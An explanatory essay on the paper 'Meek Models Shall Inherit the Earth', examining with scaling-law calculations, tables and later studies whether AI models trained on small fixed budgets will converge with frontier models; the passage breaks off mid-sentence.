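# "Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth": the argument that cheaply trained AI models will catch up with the frontier

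## How does the paper argue that cheaply trained models will catch up?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) predicts that AI models trained on a small, fixed budget will in time perform almost as well as the most expensive models, even if spending on the expensive ones keeps growing exponentially. The title adapts a line from the Sermon on the Mount. The "meek" are models with little money behind them, which compete with frontier models, the best at any given time, built by a few rich companies. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson work at MIT FutureTech, a group that studies the economics and technical foundations of progress in computing. They posted the short paper online on 10 July 2025 and presented it at the Workshop on Technical AI Governance of ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

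Gundlach and colleagues argue that if one company multiplies its spending every year and another never spends more than $1,000, the difference in their models' performance will not grow without limit, even though the difference in spending will. They reason that each further increase in computing power improves a model by less than the one before, while cheaper chips and better methods keep improving the model that $1,000 can buy.

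### Loss, scaling laws and effective compute

Developers train a language model to predict text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on that step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave that token a probability of one in ten, for example, the loss is ln 10, or about 2.3. Researchers report the average loss over a large body of text that the model was not trained on, and a lower average means better predictions.

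The average can never reach zero, because text is not fully predictable. What remains above that floor is the reducible loss, and more computing power can remove it. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how fast. Gundlach and colleagues use a version of the "Chinchilla" law, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022:

L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model, and 1.7 is the floor. At the floor, predicting the next token is about as uncertain as choosing among five or six equally likely ones. The argument depends mainly on the exponent being small. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.155), or about 0.70, removing about 30% of it. Halving the reducible loss takes roughly 87 times the compute, and halving it again takes another factor of 87 but removes only half as much.

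Better methods also let developers get more from the same compute. If a new training method reaches the same loss with half the operations, a developer who adopts it can match someone with twice the compute and the old method. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the gain from better algorithms and data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the usual picture as a curve of capability against compute that shifts sideways each year by some factor. This picture makes an important assumption, that the curve keeps its shape as it moves.

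All of this concerns training. The paper has a separate calculation for people who only want to run a finished model (inference).

### Two builders

Thompson explains the set-up most simply in slides for the World Bank, also titled *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. Two model builders both have access to the newest algorithms and the newest chips, for instance through the cloud. Both start with $1,000, but one keeps spending $1,000 a year while the other multiplies its spending by 3.6 each year.

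At about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, $1,000 buys 10²⁰ FLOP, for which the scaling law gives a reducible loss of 0.85 and a total loss of 2.55. Three yearly growth factors determine how losses change from there. Hardware gives 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, in line with Moore's law. Algorithmic progress contributes a factor of 2.8, which the paper takes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). Their study, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The third factor, growth in spending, applies only to the frontier builder. Compute for the largest models grew about fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022, and dividing that by the hardware gain of 1.4 gives a spending growth factor of 3.57.

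So the meek model's effective compute grows by 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 times a year, and the frontier's by 3.92 × 3.57 = 14 times. Putting both into the scaling law gives the loss gap, the meek model's loss minus the frontier model's, after t years:

gap(t) = 0.85 × [3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)]

The floor of 1.7 cancels out of the difference between the two models' losses. Each year the meek model's reducible loss falls by about 19% and the frontier model's by about 34%. Early on, both have plenty of reducible loss left, so the gap widens. Later, the frontier model has so little left that 34% of it is less than 19% of what the meek model still has, and the gap begins to close.

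The changeover comes where the derivative of the gap is zero:

t* = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

Gundlach and colleagues call this the inflection point, but strictly it is the maximum, where the gap is widest. The curve's inflection point, where its fall starts to slow down, comes at exactly twice that time, 6.7 years. Murray reports in *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, that the gap peaks after "roughly five years". That figure matches neither date, and the article doesn't show how it was derived. The published formula and parameters put the peak at 3.3 years.

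Time is counted from the last year in which the meek budget could pay for a frontier model. "Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth" puts that year at 2017 for a budget of $1,000, so the gap is widest around 2020 and year 10 is 2027. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, cost an estimated $25,000 to $50,000 to train. For a budget of that size, the gap is widest in about 2022, again 3.3 years after the start. The starting budget does not appear in the formula for t*, so it affects the size of the gap and the date of the peak but not the number of years until the peak.

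The exponent matters more. An older scaling law, which Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020, has an exponent of 0.057. With that value, the formula gives a peak after about nine years ("Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth" says about ten).

### What closes and what keeps growing

The table compares the two builders over 20 years. The time lag in the last column is how long ago the frontier model was at the meek model's current level.

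| Year | Frontier spending | Meek reducible loss | Frontier reducible loss | Loss gap | Ratio of reducible losses | Time lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.0123 | 0.0002 | 0.012 | 52 | 9.6 |

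The loss gap shrinks, as the title suggests. It peaks at 0.20, drops by more than half by year 10, and is close to zero by year 20. But the meek model falls further behind on two other measures. It has seven times as much reducible loss left as the frontier model at year 10, and 52 times as much at year 20. The time lag is always 48% of the time elapsed, so it grows by nearly six months every year. At year 20, the meek model has only just matched the level the frontier reached about 9.6 years earlier.

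The difference in loss, the ratio and the lag all describe the same two curves, so they do not contradict each other. The cheaply trained model catches up only when the gap is measured as a difference in loss. Loss is only a proxy for capability, so it is a separate question which of these measures, if any, tracks something people care about.

In the last row, the frontier builder spends $110 trillion on a training run, which is about a year's output of the whole world economy, so it could not realistically follow this path for 20 years. In an appendix, Gundlach and colleagues let the growth of AI training slow or stop after five years and find little effect on the loss gap. If the frontier's spending freezes at its year-5 level, the formula gives a gap of 0.064 at year 10 instead of 0.088. The ratio then stays at 2.7 and the lag settles at 4.7 years.

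Late in the process, the gap consists almost entirely of the meek model's reducible loss (0.0121 out of 0.0123 in year 20). Further progress at the frontier then hardly affects the gap, because the frontier model has almost no reducible loss left. The paper's results therefore look robust in its plotted sensitivity checks, which vary either the frontier's starting advantage in money or the growth of its spending. The time to convergence depends on how fast the meek model improves, and the largest part of that improvement comes from the factor of 2.8 for algorithms.

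Even taken at face value, that number is imprecise. Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months. The gap falls to 0.088 in about 6 years with the shortest halving time and about 15 years with the longest.

### Do cheap models get the same algorithmic progress?

A more serious problem is that the paper uses the same figure of 2.8 for both builders. Two later studies from MIT FutureTech, each sharing at least one author with the paper, give reasons to doubt that assumption.

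An improvement may help little in a small training run and a great deal in a large one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a technique might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP, which is the meek builder's starting budget, and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for such effects by training small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models, dating from 2017) and removing later refinements such as newer activation functions, normalisation methods and position encodings. Most of these refinements improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move to the transformer itself, improved efficiency only 7.9 times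 at small scale, rather than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate gains. Ho and colleagues had estimated a total gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, most of which these results left unexplained.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the architecture that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's advantage widens with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. Removing the transformer's post-2017 refinements barely changed its exponent. They also calculated a second gain that grows with scale, which came from the Chinchilla researchers' correction to how developers should divide compute between a bigger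 model and more data.

Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, the improvements together give a 3,360-fold gain. The two scale-dependent ones account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the whole gain may be only about 20-fold, less than the gain from hardware over a similar period. Much of what Ho and colleagues measured as progress over time may therefore have come from scaling up, in which case a meek builder would benefit much less from it. With a fixed budget, the builder's raw compute grows only as chips improve, about 29-fold in ten years, while the frontier's grows by a factor of ten million.

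The exact figures are unreliable. The experiments stop several orders of magnitude short of 2023's training runs, and Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic. When the researchers change the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave the total as 6,930 in an earlier abstract, in the ICML 2026 programme, and gives it as 3,360 in the revised text. The finding that the two scale-dependent changes supply most of the gain is more reliable, since it holds throughout that sensitivity test.

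Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of the same results to compare progress with and without growing compute. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold along the historical path of growing compute, but only 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 7 months with growing compute and about every 13 months with fixed compute, where it grew about 1.9 times a year. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers, which a builder who already uses them cannot repeat.

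A direct measurement of efficiency gains near the meek budget gives a still lower rate. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, researchers took a public model recipe and a public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Efficiency rose by a factor of 1.57 a year, mostly because of better data. The researchers say this figure may be too low because they left out improved tokenizers, synthetic data and anything that pays off only at scale, though gains that require scale wouldn't help a meek builder.

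Feeding the slower rates to the meek model alone, with the frontier still growing 14-fold a year, shows what is at stake:

| Yearly algorithmic gain for the meek model | Widest gap | Gap at year 10 | Years until the gap falls to 0.088 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 (original paper) | 0.20 | 0.088 | 10 |
| 1.9 (Forethought, compute held fixed) | 0.30 | 0.17 | 15 |
| 1.57 (Dwarkesh Podcast) | 0.36 | 0.24 | 19 |
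| 1.0 (hardware progress only) | 0.55 | 0.49 | 43 |

This calculation is rough, because the 1.57 comes from benchmark scores rather than loss, and real progress is unlikely to run at a constant rate for decades. Still, the gap closes in every row, though the date when it closes varies a lot from row to row.

### Private know-how

The other doubt is that developers do not publish everything, so a meek builder gets only what leaks out or what someone gives away. Ho's estimate assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any one time, an assumption Ho now calls "clearly false" in the Epoch AI article.

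Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure the progress that developers don't share. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with each model's training compute and score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then used a regression to divide the differences in score among compute, progress shared by everyone, the identity of the developer, and a remainder particular to each model. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance. Some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. Even within a single company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

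The evidence partly supports and partly weakens the meek argument. If compute explains most of the frontier's performance, the leaders' advantage doesn't come from secret methods, and a meek builder loses less by not knowing them. Shared progress was worth a factor of 7.5 over the year and a half or so between the first and last groups of models. That is more than threefold a year, no slower than the 2.8 in the original paper. But in the regression, all of that gain comes between the first and middle groups and none between the middle and last, and a single jump gives little support to a model that depends on steady compounding.

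Mertens and colleagues also find that private know-how matters most in small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold, with private and shared improvements contributing about equally. Small models are therefore improving quickly, but the best are often made by large companies with private data and a strong "teacher" model whose outputs the small one can learn from. This process, called distillation, can take very little compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's capability for 3% of the teacher's training compute. Developers with small budgets benefit from some of the frontier's spending if they can distil from a frontier model, but otherwise have to rely on published methods. The original equations leave out distillation, which would speed up convergence. Mertens and colleagues leave out reasoning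 models, and their compute figures for the big proprietary models are outside estimates, although their main results hold without them.

In July 2026 the MIT group answered both doubts in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all three from the original paper. They argue that scale-dependent progress does not change the essential result, because it amounts to multiplying the frontier's growth in spending by a further factor, and the gap in loss tends to zero however fast the frontier grows. They concede that progress for meek models "could conceivably slow substantially" because of secrecy, but maintain that the result holds in the long run as long as shared progress does not stop altogether.

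This is right about the limit, because both terms in the gap shrink to zero as long as the meek model's effective compute keeps growing at some constant rate. In the equations, hardware progress alone would be enough. The reply on scale is incomplete, though, because it applies the whole correction to the frontier model, where it affects the final outcome least, and leaves the meek model's 2.8 unchanged. The experiments suggest that this number is too high for a builder who never scales up, and the bottom rows of the second table show the effect of lowering it. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that convergence "may take a long time" and that frontier models may pull ahead in the meantime. With hardware progress alone, a meek builder who started in 2017 would wait until about 2060 to reach the gap that the original paper's numbers give for 2027.

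## Does a shrinking loss gap mean a shrinking capability gap?

It isn't obvious what a difference of 0.09 in loss means for how well a model answers questions, writes software or wins arguments. Gundlach and colleagues therefore translate loss into other measures, and the meek model still catches up on each of them. A year later the same group showed that the outcome depends heavily on the choice of measure.

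Loss and capability are connected. Du (2024) compared transformers of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text. Models with equal loss performed equally well on a range of tasks, provided that they shared the same text collection, tokenizer and architecture. On some tasks, however, models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a certain threshold. At the original paper's growth rates, if the frontier model gains such an ability in year 5, the $1,000 model gains it in about year 9.7. Until then, the $1,000 model lacks the ability, however close the two losses are.

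### From loss to test scores

Gundlach and colleagues start with MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of existing models:

score = A / (1 + e^(−k(L − x₀))) + b

Here L is the loss, and k is negative, so the score rises as loss falls. The score stays close to the floor b while loss is high, climbs steeply around x₀ and levels off near A + b. The gap between the two builders' scores on this curve is therefore small at first, then large, then small again as both models approach the top. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the losses used in the fit from each model's size and amount of training data, using the Chinchilla law, rather than measuring them. The curve therefore relates scores to training inputs and does not account for what a particular model gained from cleaner data or better fine-tuning.

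Most useful work requires more than one correct step. If a model gets each step right with probability s, and the steps are independent, it completes a task of p steps with probability s^p. Gundlach and colleagues use the fitted MMLU score as s and find that the frontier's advantage lasts longer on tasks with more steps. Suppose the frontier model gets 99% of single steps right and the meek model 95%. That four-point gap grows to 46 points on a 20-step task, which the frontier model completes 82% of the time and the meek model 36%.

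In the paper's graph, the frontier's greatest lead shrinks as tasks take more steps, which looks like the opposite result. This happens because no model in the dataset scored above 80%, so the fitted curve levels off there. Even the best possible model would then complete a five-step task only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and no lead can be larger than that. Gundlach and colleagues note that the effect would be weaker on tasks where models reach high accuracy.

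### Telling two models apart

A test with a maximum score may stop showing differences that still exist, so the paper also includes an argument that doesn't rely on tests. It adapts a framework that Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published at Epoch AI in 2023. An ideal observer reads human text one token at a time and sees the probability that each of two models gave to that token. The observer adds up the logarithms of the ratios between those probabilities and names the better model once the total passes a threshold.

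For a 5% chance of error, the threshold is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, in either direction. The total ends at the right threshold 95% of the time and at the wrong one 5% of the time, so its average final value is 0.9 × 2.94 = 2.65. Each token moves the total by the loss gap, on average. This gives:

expected tokens = 2.65 / loss gap

The observer needs about 13 tokens to tell the two models apart when the gap is widest, 30 at year 10 and 219 at year 20. Since the number keeps growing, Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the models become harder to distinguish.

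After 20 years of diverging budgets, an ideal observer would still need only 219 tokens, a longish paragraph, to tell the two models apart. A real reader would need more, and the paper accounts for this by multiplying the number of tokens by a factor. The observer would need fewer tokens on specialised text, so two models that are hard to tell apart on ordinary prose might be quickly distinguished on a mathematical proof.

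### What loss leaves out

A model can lack an entire skill and still have almost the same average loss on ordinary text as a model that has it. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of elementary mathematics. Few tokens depend on it, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict those few. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a digit that can be worked out by addition, and a model that can't add spreads its probability evenly over the ten digits. Its average loss is then only 0.00023 higher than that of a model that adds perfectly, or about a fiftieth of the loss gap at year 20.

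They also doubt that loss captures performance in contests. A competitor wins by steering towards situations that its opponent doesn't know, so a player that is only slightly worse overall can lose most games. A player with exponentially growing compute might keep extending its lead, although returns could diminish again as both sides approach perfect play.

Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their results apply to models trained with newer methods. They explain convergence as models approaching a fixed target, the distribution of human text. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, and synthetic data, which models generate, both change that target. A model trained in these ways can learn skills that go beyond imitating people.

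Evidence from late 2026 supports this doubt. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models and argued for loss as a key measure of AI progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning.

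*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports losses and capability scores for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses of 0.902 to 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but its score of 137 is below those of o1 and o3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models.

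Loss still helps predict capability. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studied 19 reasoning models with downloadable parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The base model's loss and the release date together predicted the capability index well (R² = 0.90). At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the yearly gain of 13.3 points for the best open models. A single yearly gain fitted models from 8 billion to a trillion parameters well, which is some evidence that improvements made after pretraining reach small models too. But the study did not compare developers' budgets, and small models can come from rich developers.

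Loss can also change without a matching change in capability. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. Two capability indices show no similar acceleration. The evaluator METR hypothesizes that this mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

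### Meek and mighty metrics

In "Two AI Metrics Diverged", Fogelson and colleagues ask which measures of performance make the gap close. By a metric they mean the whole curve that relates training compute C to performance P(C), and they require the curve to be smooth and never to fall as compute rises. Let the meek model's effective compute grow by a factor a each year and the frontier's by a larger factor b, from the same starting point C₀. The metric is meek if

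P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t → ∞

for every C₀ and every pair of growth factors with b > a > 1. Otherwise it is mighty. The gap on a mighty metric may grow for ever, or it may settle at some constant size.

Every metric with an upper limit is meek. If performance never falls as compute grows and has an upper bound, it must converge to its least upper bound, M. Both models' compute grows without limit, so both performances converge to M and the difference between them converges to zero. The growth factors of compute affect only how long this takes.

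The MMLU argument relies on an S-shaped curve, which always levels off, so it would have predicted convergence whatever the scores were. The fit can suggest when the gap might close, but it isn't evidence that the gap will close.

Metrics without an upper limit can also be meek. This happens exactly when they grow so slowly that P(C) / log log C tends to zero. The logarithms of the two models' compute are t log b + log C₀ and t log a + log C₀, so their ratio approaches log b / log a. The difference between the models' values of log log C therefore approaches a constant, the logarithm of that ratio. With the original paper's growth factors of 14 and 3.92, a metric equal to log log C would leave a permanent gap of 0.66.

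Very little grows more slowly than log log C. Raising compute a million-fold, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ FLOP, increases it only from 3.83 to 4.09. So in practice, a metric that has no ceiling and changes noticeably with compute is almost certain to be mighty.

The theorem for unbounded metrics also assumes that, beyond some point, the derivative of P with respect to log log C only rises or only falls. This excludes curves that alternate forever between plateaus and sudden jumps. Such a curve could grow very slowly on average and still open a new gap at every jump, because the frontier model would reach each jump first.

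### One capability, two metrics

The same ability can often be scored on either kind of metric. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each stretch. This engineer will notice less and less difference between a cheap model and an expensive one, because success can't exceed 100%. The other wants the agent to take on the longest possible task at a tolerable failure rate, and for this engineer the expensive model keeps getting further ahead.

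Accuracy shows why. If an answer takes T tokens and the model has reducible loss L, the chance of getting every token right is roughly e^(−LT), so the error rate is about LT when it is small. Halving the error means halving the reducible loss, which takes about 90 times the compute. Accuracy has a ceiling, so it is meek. But an operator who runs a system unattended a million times a day may care about each tenfold cut in errors, from 99% accuracy to 99.9% and then to 99.99%. The number of nines has no ceiling and rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so it is mighty. Each further nine takes roughly three million times the compute. At the original growth rates, the frontier model adds one about every 5.6 years and the meek model about every 11. After 20 years the two accuracies are nearly equal, but the meek model makes 52 times as many errors.

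Epoch AI's capability index behaves similarly. It is built from tests with maximum scores, but the index has no maximum and rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. Epoch AI put GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.55 in March 2026. On such a scale, a constant difference in compute growth rates widens the gap by the same amount every year.

In games, the two metrics are win rate and Bradley–Terry strength, a number for each player, set so that a player of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 in three games out of four. Elo ratings are the same strengths on a logarithmic scale. Researchers have found that in several board games Elo rises in line with the logarithm of training compute, so strength grows as a power of compute, which makes it a mighty metric. Win rate against a fixed opponent is meek. For example, a cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so extra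 strength makes no difference to that contest. But if the frontier model plays the cheaply trained one, the ratio of their strengths keeps growing and the frontier model's share of wins approaches 100%.

The last example uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. If a task has n independent steps and the model fails each with a small probability ε, it succeeds half the time when n is about 0.69/ε. Halving the error per step therefore doubles the horizon, which grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

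Fogelson and colleagues calculate this using constants from METR's data. The frontier's horizon doubles every seven months and passes one hour at the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. The frontier and meek models both start level with GPT-4 in March 2023, and the meek model then follows the frontier's path at 0.55 times the speed. Their published code gives the following figures, with a 160-hour task (about a month's work) added for comparison.

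| Years after March 2023 | Frontier horizon | Meek horizon | Frontier success, 4-hour task | Meek success, 4-hour task | Gap, 4-hour task | Gap, 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 hours | 42 minutes | 47% | 18% | 29 points | 3 points |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 87% | 41% | 47 points | 20 points |
| 10 | 14,300 hours | 67 hours | 99.9% | 92% | 8 points | 66 points |

By year 10 the gap on four-hour tasks has almost closed, but the frontier's horizon is about 200 times longer than the meek model's. The gap on month-long tasks is still close to its maximum of 74 points. That gap will close too, but by then the frontier will be ahead on even longer tasks.

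These figures, which Fogelson and colleagues call stylised estimates, illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts. The meek builder here keeps spending what GPT-4 cost, which is far more than $1,000. The calculation also attributes the whole seven-month trend to growing effective compute. If error per step fell only as fast as reducible loss does in the original paper, the frontier's horizon would double about every 20 months. Something else must have contributed to the faster trend, and reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

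### Prizes for the best model, and the next ten years

Some rewards depend only on who comes first. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, a lead of a thousandth of a point is worth as much as a lead of 50 points. Fogelson and colleagues exclude these positional rewards from their framework because they depend on several models' performance at once and can jump when one model overtakes another. Capabilities could then converge completely in the limit while the frontier model won every contract along the way. If luck affects the result, the size of the lead matters again, and the chance of winning can be treated as a win rate.

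The theorems also don't specify when the gap will narrow. On any meek metric, a gap that opens will widen before it narrows, as the loss gap does. If compute grew only as a power of time instead of exponentially, the same metrics would still be meek, but convergence would take longer.

It is also uncertain how close the frontier is to the floor of its loss curve. By the original formula, it should have almost nothing left to gain by 2027. But Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows where the floor is, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, so its numbers are not directly comparable with the formula's. Even so, the recent acceleration makes it seem unlikely that the frontier has nearly reached its floor. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026)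 lists a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

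## Has the gap been closing in practice?

Most people who use AI pay to run a model that a company has already built instead of training their own. Gundlach and colleagues predict much faster convergence for these users than for the builder with $1,000 to spend on training.

Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a user who can spend one cent per million tokens. The quality of the model this buys depends mainly on its size, and larger models cost more to run because they need more arithmetic for every token. The same budget buys a better model as chips get cheaper, engineers find more efficient ways to run models, and better training fits the same ability into fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Gundlach and colleagues put the combined gain at a factor of 9 a year, the slowest of the price trends in an Epoch AI study.

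Under the Chinchilla law, a model 9 times larger should also train on 9 times as much text, which takes 81 times the compute. Multiplying by 2.8 for better training algorithms gives 227. So the effective training compute behind the model that one cent can run grows 227-fold a year, against 14-fold at the frontier:

gap(t) = 1070 × [(227ᵗ × C₁)^(−0.155) − (14ᵗ × C₀)^(−0.155)], or zero if this is negative

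C₀ is the frontier model's training compute at the start, and C₁ is the compute behind the best model the user can then afford. The gap stops at zero because a user who can afford the frontier model has nothing better to buy. (The paper prints the two losses in the opposite order, which would make the gap zero for as long as the user is behind.)

With compute growing fivefold a year, frontier models get about 2.2 times larger each year, while the model size a user can afford grows 9 times. A user who can now afford a model one-thousandth the size of the frontier model would therefore catch up in about five years. Even if the factor of 9 is far too high, the user would still catch up eventually as long as the true factor is above 2.2. Gundlach and colleagues admit that they count some algorithmic progress twice, but leaving out the factor of 2.8 still gives 81-fold growth against 14-fold.

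One weakness is that the budget is per token. Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer, so a fixed price per token doesn't mean a fixed price per answer. The user also depends on someone offering the frontier model for sale or download.

### The paper's own tests

Gundlach and colleagues checked both halves of their argument against data from May 2025. For inference, they compared the best MMLU-Pro score among models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens with the best score at any price, using the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The gap was largest in 2023–2024 and then shrank quickly, which they call "a remarkable convergence", although they had expected expensive reasoning models to pull ahead.

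This fits the prediction but is fairly weak support for it. The price range is 50 to 100 times the budget in the model, and because MMLU-Pro has a maximum score, the gap on it has to close eventually.

"Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth" had no estimates of training compute, so it used the number of parameters as a stand-in. By that measure, the gap between small models and the best ones looked constant or growing, and the paper calls the data inconclusive. Parameter counts are public only for open models. They also mislead when a developer trains a small model on unusually large amounts of text, or distils it from a larger one.

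"Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth" argues that a growing gap is still consistent with its predictions. It treats models with 7 billion parameters as the state of the art in 2023, which puts the widest gap around 2027. The 2023 date is hard to defend, since OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020. If the starting date were around 2019 instead, the gap should have begun to shrink by about 2023, and the parameter data would count against the paper's model.

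### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers have since measured a related gap more carefully, the one between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI tracks this gap on its capability index, the ECI, and its *Open-weight models* also lists results for cyber skills and for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a separate estimate for cyber skills from the UK AI Security Institute. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the gap with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

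| Date | Measure | Time lag | Gap in score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | ECI, average | 3 months | 7 points | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | ECI, average since January | 4 months | 8 points | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, one model (GLM-5.2) | 3.4 months | 9 points | yaroslavvb |
| August 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 4–7 months | not given | Semafor |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly, 60 photos | about 7 months | not given | Epoch AI |
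| October 2026 | Cyber version of the ECI, one model (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months | not given | Epoch AI |

The evidence on the trend is mixed. Semafor reports that the leading open models are closing the gap in cyber capabilities, but the ECI doesn't show the same for general capability. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the ECI gap as widening slightly between October and May. The change is small enough to be noise, since Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Quantifies the Open vs. Closed AI Gap* gives a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points for the May figure. The scores of individual models are even less certain. In April 2026, Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, but their intervals (148–159 and 156–167) overlap.

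Growth rates also suggest that the gap is slowly widening. Ivanov compares the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open reasoning models with Epoch AI's figure of 16.6 for the whole frontier, though the two trends may not cover quite the same period.

Open models trail closed ones by longer on the narrower tests than on the general index. This may be because developers of open models concentrate on the well-known benchmarks, which would make the general index understate the lag. But the samples are small, and the closed companies may be further ahead in cyber specifically.

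Many buyers care mainly about whether a cheap model is good enough. By that standard, open models improved a lot in the summer of 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1, the open model that drew wide attention in January 2025, for economically valuable work. They judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

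### Why these figures don't test the paper directly

The developers of leading open models use far more compute than the paper assumes for meek models. By the paper's figures, a meek budget of $1,000 buys about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, released in January, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 3,000 times as much.

The size of the lag supports the same conclusion. In the paper's equations, a developer on a fixed budget falls almost six months further behind every year. Open models have stayed about three or four months behind on the general index, so their effective compute must be growing nearly as fast as the frontier's, through some mix of spending, better methods and borrowing from others' work.

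Still, Epoch AI's data contain something close to a fixed-compute experiment. Several leading open models from 2025 and early 2026 used similar amounts of training compute:

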